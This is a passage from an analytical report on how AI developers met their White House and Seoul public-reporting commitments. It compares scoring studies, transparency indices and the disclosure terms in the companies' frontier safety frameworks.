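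The researchers accepted only what companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, which ruled out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They began with sources such as model cards, technical reports, blog posts and product policies, then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for anything they had missed. For questions about a particular model, they assessed each company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3.

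Two of the authors scored every item separately, and the whole team settled any disagreements. The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements (75.6%), which is roughly midway between full agreement and the 50% or so expected from tossing coins. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to the pledge's ambiguous wording, and they wrote more specific criteria as they went along. The table gives the criteria for public reporting and the number of companies that met each one.

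| Indicator | What earned the point | Companies (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Public documentation of what the flagship model can do | 16 |
| Limitations | Limitations of the company's own model, not of AI in general | 12 |
| Appropriate uses | The uses the company intends | 12 |
| Inappropriate uses | Unintended and prohibited uses | 15 |
| Safety evaluations | Evaluations of severe risks, such as weapons or child safety, and not only of toxicity and bias | 5 |
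| Societal risks | A description of the model's effects on risks such as fairness and bias | 7 |
| Adversarial testing | Results of tests done to judge whether the model was fit for deployment | 5 |

### What the companies had published

Anthropic was the only company to get all seven points. Apple got one, for describing its models' capabilities.

| Company | Points (of 7) | Score | What the scorers did not find |
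|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 100% | Nothing missing |
| Amazon, Google | 6 | 86% | Adversarial test results |
| IBM, Nvidia | 6 | 86% | Safety evaluations for severe risks |
| Cohere | 5 | 71% | Safety evaluations, adversarial test results |
| Meta | 5 | 71% | Societal risks, adversarial test results |
| Microsoft | 5 | 71% | Safety evaluations, societal risks |
| OpenAI | 5 | 71% | Limitations, appropriate uses |
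| Salesforce, Stability AI | 4 | 57% | Safety evaluations, societal risks, adversarial test results |
| Adobe, Inflection | 3 | 43% | The same three, and appropriate uses |
| Palantir, Scale AI | 3 | 43% | The same three, and limitations |
| Apple | 1 | 14% | Everything except capabilities |

The ranking can mislead because every indicator counts equally. Nvidia scored 86% and OpenAI 71%, although Nvidia, unlike OpenAI, had not published evaluations for severe risks. Only Anthropic and OpenAI got all three points for safety evaluations, societal risks and adversarial testing. A reader who wants to know whether a model is dangerous is better off looking at those three indicators instead of the total.

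Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta described their red-teaming but did not publish the results. This is one of the clearest shortfalls in the study, since companies were supposed to report results under the pledge, and its exception for withholding information would hardly justify leaving them all out.

The large AI developers did much better on the three harder items. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong, earned 67% of the available points, compared with 17% for the other ten companies. Part of the gap may reflect what those ten companies make. Palantir and Scale AI, for example, had no flagship model to score, so the researchers scored a software platform from each instead.

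### OpenAI, point by point

OpenAI's score shows how much the results depend on individual judgements. Most of the evidence comes from the system card for o1, the company's flagship model at the end of 2024.

| Indicator | Evidence the scorers cited | Point |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | OpenAI described what o1 could do when it released the model | 1 |
| Limitations | The system card covers several safety challenges but does not describe the model's limitations comprehensively | 0 |
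| Appropriate uses | The usage policies list only prohibited uses | 0 |
| Inappropriate uses | The usage policies list prohibited uses | 1 |
| Safety evaluations | The system card includes them | 1 |
| Societal risks | The system card assesses weapons risks and effects on industries and occupations | 1 |
| Adversarial testing | The system card gives results from external red-teaming | 1 |

OpenAI got zero for limitations but should probably have received the point, which would have raised its score to 86%. The criterion asks for limitations specific to the model and does not require a comprehensive account. Google received the point for a short section at the end of its Gemini technical report noting that there were limitations, and Cohere received it for listing the languages its model supports.

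OpenAI's point for societal risks looks generous, at least based on the scorers' explanation, which mentions neither fairness nor bias. Meta had published tests for weapons, cybersecurity and child safety risks, but got no point because it had not reported on fairness and bias. If OpenAI had lost this point and gained nothing for limitations, it would have scored 57%.

Reasonable scorers could therefore have given OpenAI from four to six points. Each point is worth 14 percentage points, so a one-point gap between two companies is weak evidence that one reports better than the other.

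### Weaknesses of the method

Companies earn points for publishing information, regardless of its quality. A company that describes one minor limitation gets the same point as one that documents every serious failure its testers found. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no indicators can lose valuable information, but they chose them because narrow questions leave less room for subjective scoring. They also released their evidence so that others could score it differently.

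More seriously, the study does not check whether a company published a report for each significant release, which is the pledge's main requirement. It accepts evidence from any public document, so a company could in principle score 100% without publishing a model card. Adobe got its point for capabilities from a press release, and Inflection got its point for inappropriate uses from its terms of service. Almost every software company has terms of service, which helps explain why 15 of the 16 met that indicator.

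Even Anthropic's perfect score is based on two documents. The scorers found test results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in an addendum, but took its limitations and intended uses from the model card for the earlier Claude 3 family. That seems acceptable if the addendum states that the older information still applies. Otherwise, readers have to guess which parts are out of date.

Scoring one flagship model per company also leaves out most releases. A company could document its best-known model thoroughly and publish nothing about its other models. The choice of flagship can also be odd. The study scored Google on Gemini 1.0, which dates from December 2023, a full year before the cut-off. For Google's intended and prohibited uses, it cites documents about Gemma, a separate family of models. Google may well have published equivalent documents for Gemini, but those citations do not show that it did.

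The criterion for safety evaluations is stricter than the pledge, which covers whatever safety evaluations a company conducted. Apple, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had all published some safety evaluations, but got no point because these did not cover severe risks. A literal reading of the pledge might earn them the point, which would raise the number of companies meeting this indicator from five to ten and the average for public reporting from 64% to 69%. Commitment 1's list of areas to test gives the stricter reading some basis, but a company that never ran such tests has arguably failed at testing rather than reporting.

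The study also counts a lack of public disclosure as failure, which is fairer for the reporting pledge than for commitments a company could fulfill privately. A company could still score zero unfairly if it withheld an evaluation under the exception for dangerous capabilities or if the researchers missed a document.

Scorers can miss published documents. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used both people and an AI agent to search for information about six companies. On average, the agent found information that the human team had missed on 13 of 100 indicators per company, and missed information that the humans had found on eight. They also sent draft scores to all 13 companies they assessed. The companies' replies raised scores by an average of almost 10 points out of 100, though some of that increase may reflect new disclosures. Wang and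 colleagues don't describe asking companies to respond to draft scores, so their zeros are more likely to include cases where a document existed but nobody found it.

The study's figures vary between and within versions, so anyone quoting them should also say which ones they are using. The long version, from September 2025, gives an overall average of 52.3% in its text, but its per-indicator table, the source of the results above, adds up to 256 points out of 480, or 53.3%. The shorter conference version gives 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its text. The discrepancies can be larger for individual companies. Microsoft's overall score is 83% in the long version's text but 73% in its table.

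Some of these differences come from decisions about which commitments apply to a company. In the long version, Palantir gets full marks for protecting model weights in the table, because the scorers did not consider it a frontier developer, but zero in the text. Changing that one score from zero to full marks raises the average for the commitment from 17% to 23%. No company got points by default for public reporting, which has an average of 64%, the second highest of the eight commitments. Watermarking has the highest average, but companies that generate no images or audio got full marks for it by default.

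### Reviews after one year

Journalists had already published two reviews in July 2024, on the first anniversary of the commitments. Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of progress on public reporting. Hindi (2024) reports in *Hickok* that Merve Hickok, a University of Michigan lecturer quoted in the article, argued for regulation.

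Heikkilä's finding seems to conflict with the later study, in which public reporting was one of the strongest areas. But Heikkilä relied on companies' replies, while the study used their published documents. The study's average also depends heavily on capabilities and permitted uses, so a reviewer who cared mainly about test results could reasonably conclude that reporting was poor.

The second review, by Transformer, put more weight on quality. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies, said that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments but that implementation was often weak. He also said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, one of the areas named in commitment 1. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying. The later study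 also found no evidence that either company's red-teaming covered self-replication.

Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in a week. A yes-or-no indicator would miss this, because OpenAI would get the same point for publishing results from a week of tests as a company that had tested for months. Readers could tell the difference only if the companies also disclosed how long they had tested.

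### Reporting since 2024

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities, grades developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, on topics from training data to how many people use a model. It does not score companies against the pledge. Its 2025 edition, published in December, is later than the White House study and assessed models that were flagships in May 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. It shares two authors and much of its method with that study, so it is not a fully independent check.

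The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two averages come from quite different tests. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged, and deliberately made several stricter. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) used the drop as its headline. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on themselves also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

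Disclosure did decline in some cases. In 2024, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation and energy it used, but in 2025 it did not. Among the White House signatories, Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost six points or fewer. Because so many indicators were new, the drops in score don't measure how much less any company disclosed.

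Several indicators resemble parts of the reporting pledge but require more. One requires a company to publish its risk evaluations when it releases the model, whereas the pledge sets no deadline. Others require the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat an evaluation. Another concerns whether the test questions overlapped with the model's training data. If they did, a high score might show only that the model was trained on the answers.

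Wan and colleagues found that companies tended to disclose evaluations of both capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed the overlap between its tests and training data. Among the developers in the Index, missing evaluations seem to be a smaller problem than evaluations that outsiders cannot check. The pledge does little about this because a company can report its results in full without publishing the code behind them.

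A company's total score in the Index does not establish whether it kept its pledge. About a third of the indicators concern the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and energy, which the White House pledge does not mention. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, even though the White House study had found no evaluations for severe risks in IBM's report on an earlier model. xAI tied for last place with 14, but its narrower Seoul pledge covered only capabilities, limitations and uses, and the total does not show how well it reported on those.

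The Index also covers only six of the 16 White House signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and OpenAI. Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part, and Stability AI did not reply. One company that declined said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy to prepare a report. Wan and colleagues do not say which companies gave these reasons.

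## Disclosure terms in the frameworks of 2023 and 2024

The first three safety frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, handle risk in similar ways, but their disclosure terms have much less in common. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), all three companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and committed to halting development or deployment if their safeguards fell short. Anthropic promised to publish model cards and evaluation results. OpenAI implied that it would publish risk ratings but did not quite promise to, and Google DeepMind promised only to publish revisions of its framework.

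The four most important texts from this period are versions 1.0 (September 2023) and 2.0 (October 2024) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the beta version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (December 2023), and version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024). The companies have since replaced all four. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now in version 3.4, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is in version 3.1, and the *Preparedness Framework* is in its second version.

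Only Anthropic's version 2.0 came after the Seoul summit, so a company broke no promise by publishing one of the other three frameworks, even if it falls short of paragraph VII or VIII. However, OpenAI's beta also had to serve as its framework for Seoul, because OpenAI still linked to it in February 2025 when reporting on its voluntary commitments. A pledge also still applies if a company's framework omits it. Google still owed the reports on significant new models that it had promised to the White House, even though its framework does not mention them.

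### Model cards and test results

Version 1.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities but do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. One measure at this level is publishing model cards for "significant new models", describing their capabilities, limitations, evaluations and intended uses. Each higher level adds to the measures of the level below, so Anthropic would still have to publish model cards for more dangerous models.

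This is close to the White House reporting pledge, and Anthropic wrote that its ASL-2 deployment measures "overlap substantially" with the 2023 commitments, which it would continue to maintain. But Anthropic's list leaves out societal risks such as bias, so a model card with nothing on fairness would satisfy the framework but not the White House pledge. The list also omits the results of adversarial testing. It covers intended uses but not inappropriate ones, although Anthropic separately promises to maintain an acceptable use policy that restricts the most harmful uses.

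Version 1.0 also contains eight "Procedural Commitments", which Anthropic said would ensure verifiable compliance. Only two of them involve telling the public anything. One covers changes to the policy, and the other is to "publicly share evaluation results after model deployment where possible", either in the first model card or later, if a delay "serves a broad safety interest". The second is clearer than the White House text about whether a company has to publish the results themselves.

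Much of the remaining information goes to Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the company consults on changes to the policy. Every quarter, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, reports to both on how well the company is following it, including any deficiencies. These reports would be very useful to anyone checking Anthropic's compliance, but the company did not promise to publish them.

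OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (Beta) makes no comparable promise. It lists system cards among OpenAI's existing safety processes but doesn't commit the company to keep publishing them. The closest it comes to a disclosure term is its plan for a Scorecard, which rates models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The Scorecard rates each area before and after safeguards.

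OpenAI calls the framework a "living document" and the Scorecard one of its three sections. Because the document is public, readers could reasonably expect the Scorecard to be public too, but OpenAI never wrote that it would publish a completed one. The beta contains only a template, with illustrative ratings and "X%" in place of results. The Effective Altruism Forum post accused OpenAI of withholding a promised scorecard for GPT-4o. That accusation is better supported by what readers could reasonably expect than by the beta's exact words.

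For severe risks, a completed Scorecard would have disclosed more than the White House pledge requires. Readers would have seen a rating, the evidence for it, and how far OpenAI thought its safeguards had lowered the risk. One entry in the template, for example, addresses whether trained biologists write better instructions for developing a dangerous agent with a search engine and GPT than with a search engine alone.

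Google DeepMind (2024) planned to test its models periodically for signs that they were approaching a "Critical Capability Level", its name for a threshold, and to write a response plan when a model's results warranted one. The framework did not promise to publish model reports or test results, and it gave the public no role in either step. Its only clear disclosure term is that "we will publish substantive revisions as appropriate".

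Two things partly explain this. Google DeepMind presented the framework as a complement to Google's existing safety practices, so it may have seen no need to mention model cards. It also called the framework exploratory and aimed to put it into practice by early 2025, so there was little to report at first. But it could still have promised to report once testing was under way, as Anthropic had done eight months earlier.

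### Reasons for releasing a model

The White House pledge calls for a report on a model. A framework can add the company's reasons for thinking that the model is safe enough to release, which the pledge does not call for. Suppose a model card gives a score of 60% on a test of virology knowledge. Readers cannot tell whether this is alarming unless they know what score would have worried the company, why it chose that test, and what it would have done if the model had scored 80%. A framework can set the threshold in advance, and the company can then explain how the model compares with it.

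Under version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company compiles a Capability Report after comprehensive testing, with its findings, its reasons for judging the model sufficiently far from each threshold, and its recommendations on deployment (Anthropic, 2024). If a model needs the stronger ASL-3 protections, the company also compiles a Safeguards Report to document those protections and argue that they are adequate. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to deploy the model, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see the reports before release.

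In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic promises the public only summaries of the reports, published when it deploys a model. A summary could still show how the company interpreted its results, which a list of scores would not. Anthropic also says that it will, where possible, describe in advance the test results that would show a model is no longer safe to store under ASL-2. Outsiders could then compare the published results with a standard the company set before it knew the outcome.

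Anthropic promises these reports only for models it tests comprehensively. It must comprehensively test a model that is "notably more capable" than the last one it tested this way, meaning that the model has at least four times as much effective compute (a measure that combines the computation used in training with improvements in algorithms) or that six months of other improvements have accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer can also order a comprehensive test at any time.

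Some models could be released without a published summary of a report. In a hypothetical case, Anthropic comprehensively tests a model in January and publishes a summary of the report. In April, it releases a successor with three times the effective compute. The successor falls below both triggers for comprehensive testing, so unless the officer intervenes, Anthropic doesn't have to write a new report and has nothing to summarise. It would still have to publish a model card if the successor was a significant new model. By August, more than six months of improvements have accumulated, so the next release needs comprehensive testing.

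OpenAI and Google DeepMind planned similar reasoning but did not promise to publish it. In the beta, OpenAI set up a Safety Advisory Group to assess evidence and recommend what to do. The company's leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group, but the board can reverse its decisions. People within the company can see these decisions, with some redactions. If the chief executive released a model against the group's advice, the public might never find out. For some dangerous models, Google DeepMind planned to use a "safety case" to set a target for how well safeguards must work, and to deploy the model only after showing that they met it. It did not promise to publish the safety case or the target.

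A framework cannot replace a model report because it covers far fewer kinds of harm. Anthropic's version 1.0 is limited to catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI's beta has a similar focus. Both companies say they address bias elsewhere. A company could therefore publish everything it promised under its framework without disclosing whether its model treats job applicants unfairly.

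### Anthropic's 2024 terms and the Seoul text

Anthropic writes in version 2.0 that the policy "helps satisfy" both its White House and Seoul commitments. This does not establish whether the commitments led Anthropic to add particular terms, but most of the new terms correspond to something in the Seoul text.

| Term in version 2.0 | Matching part of the Seoul text | What Anthropic does not promise |
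|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Capability and Safeguards Reports | Paragraph VII | To publish the full reports |
| Plans for current and future assessments and safeguards | Paragraph VII | To include sensitive details |
| Periodic information on internal reports of possible non-compliance | Paragraph VII | To publish it at a set interval |
| Advice from outside experts on assessments | Paragraph VIII | To name the experts or publish their advice |
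| A third-party review of compliance, about once a year | Paragraph VIII | To publish the review |
| Notice to the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2 protection | Paragraph VII, on trusted actors | To give the government the test results |
| A change log | Opening section, on changes of approach | To give reasons for each change |

Paragraph VII concerns implementation in general, which should include failures, though these are harder for a company to disclose than successes. Anthropic promises to release information about internal reports that it may have broken its own policy, along with "other implementation challenges". This term is loose, since the company decides how much to reveal and how often, but neither the OpenAI nor the Google DeepMind framework contains anything like it.

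Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of an employer, in a way that would stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. If it does use such a clause, employees can disclose that the clause exists. Neither pledge asks for this, but it could give outsiders another way to learn about problems the company has not reported.

On balance, version 2.0 has stronger disclosure terms than version 1.0 because it adds the company's reasoning and information about its failures, but a reader who wants the raw results might prefer the older wording. Anthropic originally promised to share "evaluation results", whereas the 2024 version refers to "key information" and summaries. A summary might contain the company's conclusions but few of the numbers behind them. The promised model cards still include evaluations, which limits the loss.

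### The role of outsiders

Anthropic's 2023 policy already gave part of the explanation that paragraph VIII would ask for. In it, Anthropic credited ARC Evals (now called METR) with substantial advice on the policy, and said it had worked with the group's parent organisation to test whether a model similar to Claude 2 could act autonomously. The tests put the model below ASL-3. For ASL-3 models, Anthropic planned to have world-class experts try to extract dangerous information from the model before release. But the policy did not mention any outside check on whether Anthropic was following it.

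The annual review added in 2024 at least partly fills that gap, but Anthropic limits it to procedure. A reviewer could confirm, for example, that the company had written a Capability Report and sent it to the board, but would not have to judge whether the report's argument was sound. Outside experts may comment on the argument, since Anthropic promises to consult them while it develops and conducts its assessments, but it says only that it "may" consult them before making a final decision.

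OpenAI made a stronger promise in its beta framework: independent third parties will audit the Scorecard evaluations and related safeguards, either by reproducing the findings or by reviewing the methods. OpenAI also said it would continue to give researchers and governments access to its models for testing. This goes beyond paragraph VIII.

The plan for audits has large gaps, though. The Safety Advisory Group sets how often they take place, and OpenAI did not promise to name the auditors or publish their findings, so outsiders would have no assured way of finding out whether an audit had happened. In two example scenarios at the end of the document, an audit confirms that safeguards have worked, but both include the condition "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found". The beta also does not specify whether anyone outside OpenAI would judge the framework itself.

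Google DeepMind was more tentative, writing that it was "exploring internal policies around alerting relevant stakeholder bodies" when a model reached an evaluation threshold, and that it would explore how to involve independent third parties in assessing and reducing risks. The timing makes this vagueness more noticeable. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss the framework the following week at the Seoul summit, where it would promise to explain these same matters.

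METR's comparison of the three frameworks put their accountability terms under the heading of "exploratory intentions". That description fits Google DeepMind's terms well, and the passage about exploring policies is the only one METR quotes for the company. But it understates version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, which makes several firm promises to publish information. METR is also not a neutral judge of these documents, since it developed the idea behind Anthropic's policy.

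### Changes to the framework

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which predates the Seoul commitments, had a stricter rule on timing than they did. It required Anthropic to note any update in the public document before putting it into effect. In Seoul, companies promised to publish changes of approach with reasons, but Anthropic's earlier policy promised reasons only in one extreme case. If a reckless rival came close to causing a global catastrophe, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions, and it would then present its case publicly "to the extent possible".

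Amendments to the 2023 policy could also reveal problems indirectly. If a model in training reached a warning threshold and Anthropic did not have the next level's safeguards in place, Anthropic had to pause training. To resume, it had to amend the policy, either because it had decided the test was too cautious or because it needed to define the next level. Anyone following the public policy would have seen the amendment and could have asked what prompted it. Version 2.0 no longer specifies the tests in advance, so Anthropic can replace a test without changing the policy.

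The 2024 version adds a change log to the rule on advance notice. Anthropic promises to record differences between versions in the log, and the first entry also explains many of them. For instance, the company extended the interval between comprehensive tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had forced teams to test often at the expense of thoroughness. That entry meets the Seoul commitment, but Anthropic could list later changes without explaining them and still keep its promise.

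OpenAI planned to write down its reasons for changing its framework but not to publish them. A team proposing a change had to submit the new wording with evidence for and against it, and the proposal then went to the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership. Google DeepMind promised to publish "substantive" revisions but did not give a timetable or mention reasons.

### Which models, and when

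Anthropic promised a model card for every significant new model, whether or not a rival had a better model, so its promise covers more models than the July 2023 pledge. OpenAI's defence of GPT-4.1, that it was not a frontier model, would not have worked under this policy. Anthropic would have had to argue that such a model was not significant, which is harder for a major product.

Like the two pledges, Anthropic's version 1.0 sets no deadline for disclosing information about a model, since it allows delays of any length for safety reasons. In the 2024 version, summaries are due "when we deploy a model", so a reader can check for one on release day. Anthropic also expects to provide updates on its plans at least every six to twelve months. OpenAI intended to update its Scorecard frequently, but the only fixed schedule in the beta is for a monthly internal report. Google DeepMind set no dates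 for disclosure.

All of these terms are weaker for models that a company uses but does not release. In a footnote to version 2.0, Anthropic writes that if it continues training a model or deploys it only in a limited way, it will "likely" share evaluation details with a US government body instead of the public. This states an expectation that Anthropic could abandon without breaking a promise, but it addresses a situation that the White House pledge does not cover.

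Companies also have information before training starts. Under version 1.0, Anthropic produced internal forecasts for executives and the board of what each new model would be able to do, including the chance that it would reach the next safety level. Belfield's proposal for disclosure before training includes expected capabilities, so Anthropic could have acted on that part by publishing a version of these forecasts.

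### What the companies keep back

The two withholding exceptions in Anthropic's policies are short and vague. In 2023 the company promised to share results "where possible". This probably means "where sensible", because a literal reading would require Anthropic to publish nearly every test result, but the policy gives no test for what is sensible. The rest of the sentence is more helpful because it treats safety as a reason to publish late, which suggests that Anthropic should eventually release results it withholds on safety grounds.

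The 2024 exception covers "sensitive details", which Anthropic does not define. The term could include instructions useful to a terrorist, but also commercial secrets or facts that would merely embarrass the company. Both pledges set narrower limits. Anthropic signed both, so it should apply their tests when it decides what is sensitive.

Version 2.0 contains one good example of how a company can withhold information from the public and still share it with selected organisations. Anthropic keeps a list of specific capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. Because publishing the list could show attackers where to concentrate their efforts, the company keeps it private but plans to share it with organisations such as government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. This closely matches the Seoul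 promise on trusted actors.

The earlier frameworks offer trusted actors less. In version 1.0 of its framework, Anthropic planned to exchange information about vulnerabilities and incidents, including red-teaming results, with other laboratories, but only once it had ASL-3 models. OpenAI offered governments access to models but did not promise to send them its findings. A government with access can run its own tests, but it might miss a problem that OpenAI had already found. Google DeepMind had not yet decided which bodies it would alert or when. Neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI had firmly promised to publish results, so their frameworks needed no exceptions for withholding them.

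### Naver and Magic

Two smaller developers, Naver and Magic, also published frameworks in 2024. Neither signed the White House commitments, so neither had pledged a full report on each model.

Magic's clearest disclosure term concerns safeguards. In a passage of its policy quoted by METR (2025), Magic says it might use measures such as training models to refuse harmful requests and monitoring their output, and promises to publish details of the full set by the time it has finished implementing the policy. This would help to satisfy paragraph VII, but any delay in implementation would also delay the disclosure.

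Naver commits to deploying AI systems only if its safeguards have proved effective, and to monitoring them afterwards. To check this promise about its conduct, readers would need evidence that the safeguards work. METR lists both companies among those with accountability measures and procedures for updating their frameworks. But METR counts internal oversight as accountability, so being listed does not establish that a company will tell the public anything.

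### The frameworks against the baseline

The table below covers the three companies that signed both pledges. "At" means that a framework's promise roughly matches the baseline, "above" that it is more extensive or more specific, and "below" that it is weaker or only implied. "Silent" means that the framework contains no promise, even if the company published the information in practice.

Some marks are close calls. Version 2.0 gets "below" for adversarial testing because Safeguards Reports should cover red-teaming, but Anthropic writes them only for models that need ASL-3 protection. Both Anthropic versions get "below" for changes because neither contains a general promise to give reasons, although their rule on timing is stricter. OpenAI's "below" for safety evaluations depends on treating the Scorecard as an implied promise, and a stricter reader would mark it "silent".

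| Baseline element | Anthropic 1.0 (2023) | OpenAI beta (2023) | Google DeepMind 1.0 (2024) | Anthropic 2.0 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on each significant model: capabilities, limitations, uses (White House) | At | Silent | Silent | At |
| Safety evaluations (White House) | At | Below | Silent | At |
| Results of adversarial testing (White House) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Below |
| Societal risks such as bias (White House) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
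| How the company carries out its framework (Seoul, VII) | Below | Below | Silent | At |
| Role of outsiders (Seoul, VIII) | Below | Below | Below | At |
| Changes of approach, with reasons (Seoul, opening section) | Below | Silent | Below | Below |
| Range of models that get a report | Above | Silent | Silent | Above |
| Timing of disclosure | At | Silent | Silent | Above |
| Limits on what the company may withhold | Below | Silent | Silent | Below |
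| Sharing withheld details with trusted actors (Seoul, VII) | Below | Below | Below | At |

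## Disclosure terms in the frameworks written for the Seoul deadline

Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI published their first safety frameworks around the Paris summit of February 2025. Microsoft and Amazon made firm promises to publish information about their models. Cohere and Meta mostly described what they already published, xAI listed information it might publish, and G42 promised an annual report. Nvidia specified who inside the company must approve a risky model.

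### Who met the deadline

Signatories had to publish a framework focused on severe risks by the summit, which opened on 10 February. Meta released its framework on 3 February and G42 on 6 February. xAI's draft is dated 10 February. Cohere (2025) announced its framework on 11 February, which was late only if the deadline was the start of the summit.

METR counted 12 published frameworks in March 2025, made up of these seven and the five from earlier years. Its December list has the same 12 names. No other signatory published a framework in between, so the companies that missed the deadline apparently felt little pressure to catch up.

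Some companies revised their existing frameworks in 2026. Microsoft issued a new version in February, xAI (2026) dated its latest version 30 June, and Meta renamed its second version the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with fuller frameworks, but says the frameworks have "weak teeth".

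The count of 12 is generous, because the Seoul text requires risk thresholds and METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the frameworks. The exceptions were Cohere's, Naver's and Nvidia's.

Cohere left them out deliberately. Cohere (2025) argues that research on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, is still immature, and focuses on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". It considers a model ready to release if tests show no significant decline in safety or performance from the previous version. Under that rule, a model that helps hackers as much as its predecessor did would pass, even if the predecessor helped them a lot. METR left IBM off its list because IBM had no framework for severe risks, and Cohere's document nearly has the same problem.

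xAI's draft had thresholds, but not final ones. xAI (2025) wrote them as "X%" with an example beside each, and expected the framework to apply only to models it had not yet begun to develop. Leaving out xAI as well as the three companies without thresholds, a strict reader would credit eight of the 20 signatories with a working framework at the deadline.

Three of the six signatories with no framework are Chinese, and China has voluntary commitments of its own. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 17 companies, including Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to assess their models' safety before release. A company can keep that promise without telling the public anything. DeepSeek, which did not sign the Seoul commitments, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack capabilities but did not publish the results.

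### The Midas Project's grades

On 19 February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) announced grades for the 16 original signatories. Anthropic received the highest, a B-, and six companies received an F. The grades reflect the quality of each policy as written and, where there was evidence, whether the company had carried it out.

The watchdog also found that ten of the 16 companies had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. That is more than the number with no framework because it includes Meta and xAI, which had both published documents. The watchdog criticised all the companies' risk thresholds, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft, as vague and incomplete.

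The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) reached a different verdict, commending Meta for fulfilling its commitments but criticising omissions and ambiguities in the framework. The two verdicts are easier to reconcile if publishing a framework and publishing an adequate one count as separate promises. Meta published its framework by the deadline, but the framework may still lack some of what the Seoul text requires.

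The Midas Project's grades are a useful early record of which companies followed through, but they are less useful for judging transparency. Each letter grade combines risk thresholds, safeguards and conduct, so it doesn't show how much a company promised to disclose.

### Firm promises from Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft wrote the most complete disclosure term of the seven. In version 1 of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it promises that information about a model's capabilities and limitations, relevant evaluations, and risk classification "will be shared publicly". The first two items repeat the heading of the White House reporting pledge. The risk classification rates a model as low, medium, high or critical risk in each of three areas. It goes further than the pledge because readers learn what Microsoft concluded from its tests.

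In its framework, Microsoft says it will take care to limit hazardous information and protect commercially sensitive information. Paragraph VII of the Seoul text allows secrecy on these two grounds, but only if the harm from disclosure would be disproportionate to the public benefit. Microsoft leaves out that test and sets no date for publication.

Another passage covers almost everything else on the White House list. Microsoft describes documentation that sets out prohibited uses, summarises evaluation results and safeguards, and identifies remaining risks such as bias. This would make a good model card, but Microsoft presents it as an example of a safety measure, intended partly for businesses that build products on the model, and does not promise to publish it.

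The framework also leaves unclear which models the public promise covers. Microsoft screens any model that used more than 100 septillion operations in its initial training, as well as any other model it expects to have frontier capabilities. Only models that show such capabilities in the screening get the deeper assessment that produces a risk classification. If Microsoft trained a model with 200 septillion operations and the screening found no frontier capabilities, there would be no risk classification to publish, and Microsoft could argue that it owed the public no other information under the framework. It could still owe a report under the White House pledge.

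Amazon is more specific about timing. Its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* commits the company to publishing information about a frontier model's safety and security evaluation "in connection with the launch", in documents such as model service cards. Neither pledge sets a deadline of this kind, so readers can hold Amazon to a stricter standard.

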